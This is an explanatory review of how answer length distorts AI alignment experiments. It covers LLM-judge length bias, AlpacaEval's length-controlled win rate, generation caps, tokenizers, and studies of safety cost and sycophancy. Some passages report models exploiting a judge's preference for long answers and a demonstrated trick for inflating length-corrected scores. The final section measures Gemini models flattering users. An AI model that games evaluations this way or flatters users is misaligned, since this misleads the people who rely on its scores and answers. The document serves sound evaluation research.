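# Output length as a confounder in AI alignment experiments

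## How output length can distort an experiment

AI alignment research studies whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. Many of its experiments compare two sets of texts written by language models, such as answers before and after some training, answers from two rival models, or honest and deceptive answers. Researchers score both sets and attribute the difference in score to the property they are studying. This is valid only if the sets don't differ in any other important way, and very often they differ in length. A longer answer has more room for a warning, a mistake or a leaked secret, and some scoring methods give higher marks to longer text regardless of content. Length can therefore account for part of the measured difference, and sometimes most of it.

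### The tools of these experiments

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If it samples, meaning that it picks at random according to those probabilities, the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. The model stops when it produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a limit the experimenter has set. Anything that makes the end-of-text token more or less likely will therefore change how long the answers are.

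Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with the desired answers. This makes the model more likely to produce text like that in the examples. The model can learn the form of the answers, including their length, along with their content.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In the common pairwise set-up, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. A reward model assigns a numerical score to a single answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers with the better one marked, then use its scores to train another model. If those scores correlate with length, this training can also change how long the other model's answers are.

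An activation probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Devbunova (2026) points out in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that such a classifier can exploit any feature that correlates with the labels. Length is one such feature. Researchers who apply a probe to every token also need a pooling rule to combine the values into one per answer. If the rule takes the maximum, a longer answer has more chances to produce a high value.

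Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't measure how the detector tells the examples apart. If the deceptive answers in a test set are mostly longer than the honest ones, a detector that only counts tokens will score well above 0.5. The labels can depend on length too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves that a bias shared by scores and labels skews AUROC rankings instead of just adding noise.

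### Confounder, mediator or part of quality

Length can occupy different places in a chain of causes, and its place decides whether a researcher should try to remove its influence.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both things being compared and so creates or distorts an association between them. Length usually becomes a confounder when the two sets of texts come from different sources, because the source determines both a text's group and its typical length, and length then affects the measurement. The first experiment in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained a classifier to tell reasoning from factual recall, using mathematics problems from one dataset and trivia questions from another. The mathematics problems were systematically longer, so the classifier could have been relying on prompt length. Strict pairing by length left only 20 examples, too few to test the classifier,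 so the researchers drew on four datasets and matched the overall distribution of lengths instead. Training data can have the same flaw. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that an apparently rapid repair of misaligned models largely disappeared once the safe training answers stopped being longer than the harmful ones.

A mediator is a factor that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Length is a mediator when training shortens a model's answers and the shorter answers contain less information. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model for a more concise style and found that it gave fewer financial risk warnings. Users do lose those warnings, but the cause may be brevity rather than a loss of the ability or willingness to warn. Length is also a post-treatment variable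 here, meaning one measured after the intervention that the intervention may have changed. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting for a mediator can shrink, inflate or even reverse the estimate of a total effect.

Length is sometimes tied to the quality under study, because more complete content makes an answer better and also takes more words. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges 25 pairs of answers in which one was a mechanically shortened copy of the other. The judges correctly picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A correction that removed all influence of length would have counted these verdicts as bias.

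An analyst cannot tell from the numbers alone whether length is a confounder or a mediator. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) explains that when adding a third variable changes an association, the arithmetic is the same for both. To tell them apart, the analyst has to know how the texts were produced. Length may be a confounder if the differences in length were already in the data, or a mediator if the training produced them.

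### A worked example

Take two models, A and B, whose answers are equally good. A judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and B writes the longer answer on 90% of prompts. B then wins 60% of the comparisons in which it is longer and 40% of those in which it is shorter:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

B has a win rate of 58% with no advantage in quality at all. In general, let p be the rate at which the judge picks the longer answer and q the share of prompts on which B writes it. B's win rate W is

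W = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

In the second form, the distortion is a product, so it vanishes if the judge is indifferent to length (p = 0.5) or if neither model gives the longer answer more often (q = 0.5). A biased judge can therefore still produce a fair ranking. *AudioJudge* (2025) reports something close to this for judges of spoken answers. On pairs that people had rated as ties, every judge tended to prefer the longer response, yet the ranking of the models barely changed. Ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias did not favour particular models.

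The 60% is an illustration, and real judges vary a good deal. Soumik also built 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with nothing of substance added. His bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so a 60/40 split without ties equals +0.20. Putting his scores into the formula, with B longer on 90% of prompts and a tie worth half a win, gives these win rates for a model with no real advantage:

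| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs (Soumik) | Resulting win rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 45% |

The negative scores are weak evidence of a preference for brevity, because with 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts. In addition, all five judges are models from 2024 and 2025.

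The positive scores also need careful interpretation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including these five, on a standard set of answer pairs with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge, and 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B. The most likely explanation for the gap is that ordinary pairs of answers differ in correctness, detail and tone, which can outweigh a length preference that shows up clearly when padding is the only difference. So p is not a fixed trait of a judge, and an experimenter has to measure it on texts like the ones in the experiment.

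Length can also affect a judge's accuracy without pushing its verdicts in one direction. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as outputs grew longer on three datasets, but not on others.

### What a generation cap does

Nearly every experiment sets a generation cap, the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one answer. The cap is a property of the test, not of the model, but it can largely determine the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the same 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the cap. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of answers hit the cap, compared with 0.2% at 1,024.

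The damage is so large because a mathematical solution ends with the number that the scorer looks for. A cap is even more harmful for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. With its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, Verma's model used all its tokens on reasoning, had an average answer length of zero and scored 8.4%. In alignment work, a cap may cut off a caveat or a warning, which often comes in the last sentence. Han refused to use a cap to shorten answers because it "would amputate a sentence-final disclosure" and so create the effect being tested.

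A cap also hides how long the answers would have been. If more than half of them hit it, the median length in tokens equals the cap. In Han's main measurement, 74.6% of the original model's answers hit a cap of 700 tokens. A re-run with ample room gave a true median of 737, so the cap had lowered the median only slightly, but nobody could have known that from the capped data.

The same output cap can affect models differently. In *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors, a cap of 7,168 tokens cut off 12% to 13% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini wrote two to three times as much for the same prompts and occasionally got stuck in endless repetition. *LatentMD* excluded the truncated answers, which is a common remedy, but this removed the longest answers only from the wordiest model.

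A low overall truncation rate can hide the same imbalance. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests that would shift power, capped answers at 5,000 tokens. Only 0.44% of all answers reached the cap, but 5.37% of Swahili answers did, and two models produced 843 of the 989 truncated Swahili answers. The researchers dropped both models from their language comparisons. Because they had counted truncated answers, they could also check the effect of leaving them out for the remaining 24 models, which changed one Swahili refusal rate only slightly, from 26.6% to 25.4%.

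Verma recommends reporting every score with the length cap, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of answers that reached the cap, and the conditions under which generation stops. Without the share of answers that reached the cap, a reader cannot tell whether a model finished its answers or was cut off.

### Characters, words and tokens

Even a finished text's length in tokens depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and each model family has its own. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that different tokenizers split the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" into four to nine tokens. For most kinds of text, including essays and code, the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20% to 50% between tokenizers. For digits and emojis, the difference was 100%.

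Differences of this size can change which of two answers counts as longer. Suppose one model writes 2,000 characters at five characters per token, and another writes 1,800 characters at four per token. The first answer has more characters, but the second has more tokens (450 rather than 400). A study that matched the two models on tokens would let the first write 25% more characters.

The unit of length also matters within a single model. Roberts and colleagues found about 25% more characters per token in essays than in technical prose, so a model whose writing becomes more technical after training can use more tokens for the same amount of text. They also tested the common rule that a token is about three quarters of a word. For everyday English words, some tokenizers average well above 0.75 words per token and others closer to 0.6. The average falls to between 0.35 and 0.45 for words drawn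 at random from a large dictionary.

A fixed counting convention matters even more when comparing languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) applies the same rules for counting words, tokens, characters and bytes to every language, and leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

### Questions to put to an experiment

Did length affect the experiment through the data, the training, or the scoring? How large was its effect, in the same units as the result? How did the researchers correct for it, and does that correction suit the way length affected the experiment? How much of the result remained after the correction?

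The scoring method can affect how much output length distorts a result. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a pattern linked to empathy from a model's activations and scored the answers in two ways. An LLM judge gave longer answers higher scores. A separate classifier, which read only the first 64 tokens, did not, and the drop it measured in one kind of empathy changed only from 0.199 to 0.193 after adjustment for length. The researchers based their claim on the classifier's results and treated the larger drop in the judge's scores as partly an effect of length.

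How much of an effect remains after accounting for length can also vary within one study. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared patient descriptions that language models wrote with and without a structured psychological outline. When the statistical model included word count, the outline's effect kept 92.4% and 93.7% of its size on two rated items. On a third item, which rated threat, the effect collapsed when the researchers compared descriptions of equal length.

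## AlpacaEval and the preference of judges for longer answers

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that ranks chat models by having an LLM judge compare their answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its developers built it to guide work on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and it later became a widely used public leaderboard. Longer answers scored better, and in 2024 its developers published a statistical correction for length. The models and judges date from 2023 and early 2024, so the size of the effect is of historical interest. The correction and the dispute about it still matter because later studies face the same choices.

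### How AlpacaEval scores a model

The benchmark consists of 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's online demo. The model under test and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

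The developers randomised the order of the answers but did not control for length, because human raters had shown similar biases on the data the developers analysed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leaderboard later showed AI systems could exploit these biases more than human raters would probably have allowed.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval: A Simple Way to Debias Automatic Evaluators" measured the judge's preference for longer answers by running the same models with three prompts: the plain instruction, a request to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and a request to be concise but complete. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail. With the plain instruction, Claude 2.1 had a win rate of 15.7%, below Mixtral 8x7B's 18.3%. Asking Claude for more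 detail raised its win rate to 24.4%, above Mixtral's plain-instruction score.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers m's answer:

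P = σ[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and turns zero into 0.5.

The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the general advantage of the tested model over the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the length of the tested model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. Because tanh flattens for large values, the first few hundred extra characters count for more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models. In the instruction term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and each model's ψ value represents how much difficulty affects it.

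The second step sets the length term to zero, as if every pair of answers were equally long, and averages the new predictions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ[ (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ]

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.21), or 55%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the tested model is no longer favored to win.

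This formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty values once, from all models together, and the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model leaves the older scores unchanged.

In the terms of the previous section, "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" treats length as a mediator. The length-controlled win rate estimates the direct effect, with the difference in length held at zero.

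### How well the correction worked

The table shows how much the win rates of five models changed between the concise and detailed prompts, before and after the correction by Dubois and colleagues.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Gap in points | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% to 51.6% | 9.7 |
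| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% to 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% to 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% to 22.0% | 6.2 |

Sensitivity to the prompt, measured as the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the size of the scores, fell from 25% to 10%. Most of it disappeared for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, however, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts only shrank from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Some of the remaining sensitivity may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

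The second test was agreement with Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues called the Arena only a "silver standard".

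The correction changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote short answers, averaging 1,140 characters, and climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral tuned on preference data averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought this pattern was consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias.

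Correcting for length gives developers a new way to inflate a model's score. They can cut its poor answers to a few characters and leave the good ones at about the baseline's length. A simple regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length second. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points too high, and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated. A rival method, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers separately, gave the manipulated model 40.8 points.

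### What the correction assumes

The length-controlled win rate estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long. Users of a wordy model still get wordy answers, so this comparison is informative only if they could have had the same content at another length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that this is a simplifying assumption. They also tested the method on only one benchmark, with fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt.

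A deeper problem is that the regression cannot tell whether the judge rewards length or whether the longer answers really are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for the case in which every answer has its own unknown quality. Let θ be an answer's quality, x its length and c the judge's length bias. The probability that the judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends on

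θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂).

Adding δx to the quality of every answer, for any number δ, and reducing the bias to c − δ leaves every predicted verdict the same, because the two changes cancel. A judge with a strong length bias would therefore produce the same data as a fair judge of answers that improve with length. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that the data contained no information about c, even after a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons.

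AlpacaEval's regression produces a definite value for φ because it assumes that each model has one overall quality and each instruction one difficulty, instead of letting every answer have its own quality. If a model writes more on the prompts where it has more of value to say, φ includes some of this real advantage, and the correction then removes it. Dubois and colleagues suggested applying the same kind of correction to the reward models used in training, where the assumption would matter just as much.

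### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators introduced style control, which applies a similar regression to human votes. They normally estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses. With style control, they add variables for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The estimated strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. This method also assumes that whatever goes along with length or formatting is style, even if it includes some substance.

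There is good reason to correct for formatting as well as length, because a correction for length alone would leave judges' preference for formatting in place. Soumik gave five LLM judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown. Four of the judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o preferred it slightly (+0.10). On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Each judge's preference for formatting was about as large as its preference for length, or larger.

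### AdapAlpaca

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argued in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length raises a win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information, and they objected to treating length as a mere nuisance. They split the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length.

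They tested the two parts separately. To test desirability, they had GPT-4 write biased, illogical or toxic answers with about as much information as its normal ones, and the win rates fell well below 50%. Repeating the same answer three times also lowered the win rate, although it tripled the length. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers without mentioning any other quality. Detailed answers beat normal ones, and normal ones beat concise ones. The win rate evidently depended on more than length, but these experiments don't show that the judge gave the extra information the right weight, since a judge can also overrate detail that a reader has no use for.

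The alternative benchmark AdapAlpaca controls for length in the comparison itself instead of correcting the result afterwards. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers, of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same range. This is a loose form of length matching, because an answer of 390 words can still be compared with a reference of 210.

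Hu and colleagues also asked people to judge the answers. The next table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-4's answers won under three prompts. In the third, which they called "Quality Enhancement", they asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Prompt | AlpacaEval: people | AlpacaEval: judge | AlpacaEval: length-controlled | AdapAlpaca: people | AdapAlpaca: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
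| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it was far from the human verdicts. That comparison is not quite fair, since people judged the answers at their actual lengths, whereas the length-controlled win rate estimates the result for equal lengths. More tellingly, human verdicts also changed when the reference answers had similar lengths. The third prompt's advantage over an even split shrank from 16.7 to 8.9 points among people and from 20.2 to 7.8 points with GPT-4 as the judge. People also responded to length, or to the content that came with it, but somewhat less than GPT-4 did.

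Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to re-estimate the benefit of preference training. They compared TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer.

| Model size | Gain from DPO on AlpacaEval | Gain from DPO on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
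| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

On this measure, 68% to 84% of the gain remained. These figures are probably too high, because the models started from higher win rates on AdapAlpaca, where the references were often shorter than AlpacaEval's. In log-odds, which account for the different starting points, the shares are 53%, 56% and 67%. By either calculation, DPO improved the models, but by less than AlpacaEval indicated.

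### Length matching in a question-answering study

*A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chacón Sartori and García, 2026) shows that a modest win rate can depend heavily on answer length, with little certainty left after lengths are matched. The study compared methods of choosing evidence for a model that answers questions by combining several scientific papers. It tested its own evolutionary search method, GADMEC, against Greedy, a simple method that takes the best-matching passages until the space is full. Both methods chose from the same 100 passages and could pass up to 2,000 tokens of evidence to the same model, whose answers were capped at 300 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the answers to 200 questions in computer science and 200 in materials science.

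The two methods could still lead to answers of different lengths, because some evidence gives a model more to write about. Before the judging began, Chacón Sartori and García therefore registered a check that used only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 200 characters.

| Field | GADMEC's win rate, all pairs | GADMEC's win rate, matched pairs | 95% interval, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
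| Computer science | 57.4% | 50.0% | 39.8% to 60.4% |
| Materials science | 58.9% | 56.1% | 46.4% to 65.2% |

In computer science, the advantage disappeared, while in materials science most of it remained. The pattern was similar for other definitions of a match. With limits from 50 to 400 characters, the win rate ranged from 44.8% to 53.7% in computer science and from 54.8% to 58.7% in materials science.

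These results are not enough to conclude that length explains the result in one field and not in the other. Both intervals for matched pairs include 50%, and they overlap considerably. Neither of the original advantages over Greedy was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Chacón Sartori and García call the difference between the fields exploratory.

Length is also a post-treatment variable in this study. If better evidence lets the model cover more aspects of a question, its answer will be longer for a good reason, and matching on length will discard many of the cases in which GADMEC helped. The 50.0% therefore does not prove that GADMEC's advantage in computer science was spurious.

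### Reversing the length difference in legal work

Matching removes the difference in length, whereas Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed it in *JudgmentBench*. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, using prompts that asked for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Practising lawyers then compared the outputs in pairs and chose the higher level 66.9% of the time.

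In 99.3% of these pairs, the higher-level output was also longer, so a person who always chose the longer text would have scored almost perfectly. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent output and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which had to be longer than the excellent output by about as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version needed about 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs.

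| Pair | Excellent output preferred, before | After reversal | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 points (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 points (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 points (11.3 to 41.1) |

After the reversal, experienced lawyers chose the supposedly weaker text more often than the excellent one. Yang and colleagues estimated the role of length with a simple model. It assumes that the excellent output gains as many points from being the longer text as it loses from being the shorter one, and that the reversal changes nothing else. Under this model, the part associated with length is half the drop, or 13.3 points, which is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. The remaining 34% has a wide interval, from 6% to 57%.

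They warn that this calculation "does not identify length bias separately from substantive quality". The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, and asking the model for a certain length may have changed its writing in other ways. A simple preference for more words is also less likely because, in the original comparisons, the lawyers were not significantly more likely to choose the higher level when the difference in length was larger. The lawyers may have responded to which text was longer, though, rather than to how much longer it was.

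### Do current judges still favour length?

Whether judges prefer longer answers depends on what the extra words contain. In the most recent controlled test, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave judges pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, with one answer clearer and more coherent than the other. It padded the worse answer in one condition and the better answer in another, and told the judges to ignore length. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, penalized it.

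A judge's dislike of padding can also lead to wrong verdicts. When the better answer was padded, all five of the 2026 judges met the study's definition of bias, which requires wrong reactions to at least 5% of prompts beyond chance. A test that pads only the worse answer would not detect this bias, because a judge that dislikes padding gets those pairs right. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, however, since padding can make an answer less clear.

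Judges can favour empty elaboration even when they penalise obvious padding. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and gave half of them extra clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler but chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content. Across 15 judges, the estimated preference for elaboration was strongest in cheap models. The coefficient for Llama 3.1 8B was +1.78, which corresponds to choosing the elaborated one of two equally good answers about 86% of the time. The coefficient was only +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, but the Opus result comes from a single set of 30 answers.

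Some judges reward length even when the content is useless. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which LLM judges of clinical answers still gave high scores to long answers paired with unrelated questions.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's verdicts on the same answers can show whether the judge favours length more than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, includes pairs that people rated as ties. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B exceeded people's preference for longer answers by the most, at 11.3 and 9.9 points, while two small models favoured longer answers slightly less than people did. None of these four is a current frontier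 model.

Longer answers can also score worse. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), GPT-5 scored how fairly AI agents had handled customers' complaints. Longer replies received lower scores on all three aspects of fairness, after adjustment for the agent and the scenario.

Norman and colleagues found near-zero correlations for 21 judges, which is consistent with these mixed results. They used one set of questions and one scoring prompt, and they caution that verbosity bias may persist with others. A researcher who uses an LLM judge to score safety or sycophancy therefore cannot infer the size of the bias, or even its direction, from a general benchmark.

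### When longer answers are better

An objection to all these corrections is that longer answers are often better. A correction that treats their deserved wins as bias will favour models that say too little.

Xu and colleagues tested a correction for length and formatting on LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs with reliable human verdicts. They used those verdicts to help fit the correction. Some of the pairs are designed to make the worse answer more attractive. In one group of these, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. The correction raised the judge's accuracy on this group from 58% to 86%. In LLMBar's natural pairs, the judge chose the longer answer 55% of the time and people did so 56% of the time, so there was little length bias to remove and the correction changed almost nothing.

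Correcting for length made the method worse at identifying the best summaries in SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The share it identified fell from 52% to 43%. Longer summaries had higher human ratings in this set. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, the share of best answers identified also fell, from 58% to 52%. Nectar is weaker evidence because GPT-4's rankings may favour detail.

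Xu and colleagues propose two ways to decide whether a correction is justified. One is to collect a small number of trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the raw scores do. In their tests, this rule never applied a harmful correction with ten or more trusted verdicts, but even with 40 it applied helpful corrections only 59% of the time.

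The other way to measure a judge's length bias is to have it compare a short and a long version of the same content. Because the two versions are equal in quality by design, any consistent preference between them is a direct measure of the bias. Such pairs are easy to make when the extra words are empty, but much harder to make for a legal analysis or a medical answer, where a longer version with exactly the same substance may not exist.

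## Judge scores in studies of safety and sycophancy

A judge's length preference matters more when its scores support a claim about safety training, flattery or empathy than when they determine a leaderboard ranking. Four studies from 2026 make such claims, three using an LLM as the judge and one using a panel of human experts.

### The cost of safety training in different languages

Safety training can make a model less helpful with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether this loss of helpfulness is greater in some languages than in others. They compared four open models with versions that rarely refuse because a developer had edited their weights to remove the activation pattern associated with refusal. Both versions of each model answered 300 harmless but suspicious-looking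 prompts in each of six languages, which gave 7,200 pairs of answers.

GPT-5-mini then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The safety cost is the altered version's win rate, and the disparity is the win rate in another language minus the win rate in English. For Gemma 3, the win rate was 17.5% in English and averaged 36.8% in the other five languages, a disparity of 19.3 points.

The judge's instructions called for concise answers but also for a check for important missing information, which could favour longer answers. Yoon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs in which the altered version's answer was 0.67 to 1.5 times as long as the original's, which kept 66% of the pairs. The length ratios in the table are medians over all pairs, and a value below 1 means the altered version wrote less.

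| Model | Length ratio, English | Length ratio, other languages | Disparity, all pairs | Disparity, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.94 to 1.07 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.94 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.96 to 1.00 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.26 | 1.12 to 1.25 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Only Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 showed a clear disadvantage for languages other than English, and it shrank by about 30% in both. Yoon and colleagues concluded that length explains part of the disparity but not most of it. They considered wordiness an unlikely cause because the altered versions of these two models did not write noticeably more than the originals in those languages.

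That argument does not account for the English baseline. In English, the altered Gemma typically wrote much less than the original, so a judge that favours length would make the alteration look less damaging in English than it was, and every other language would look worse by comparison. All four models fit this pattern. The disparity is positive where the length ratio is lower in English than elsewhere, close to zero where it is about the same, and negative where it is higher.

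Refusals could produce the same pattern without any length bias. Refusals are usually short, so a pair in which only the original model refuses will often fall outside the length limits, even though it is the clearest case of a real difference in quality. The original Gemma refused about 13% of the English prompts and 21% of the others. If the judge always preferred the altered version when only the original refused, leaving out just those pairs would reduce the disparity to about 14 points for Gemma and 8 for Qwen2.5, almost the same as matching did. The 30% reduction therefore does not measure the judge's length bias, because some or all of it may be a real difference in quality that matching removed.

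### Sycophancy in Gemini models

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) measured it in eight variants of Gemini with 350 prompts in seven categories. Each prompt came with no special instruction, a short instruction to put truth before agreement, or a longer procedure for checking facts. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 8,830 responses for sycophancy from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

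Without special instructions, the models were most sycophantic when users demanded praise (3.27) and least sycophantic when users proposed something unethical (1.72). Gemini 2.5 did worse than the generations before and after it. The short instruction cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16.

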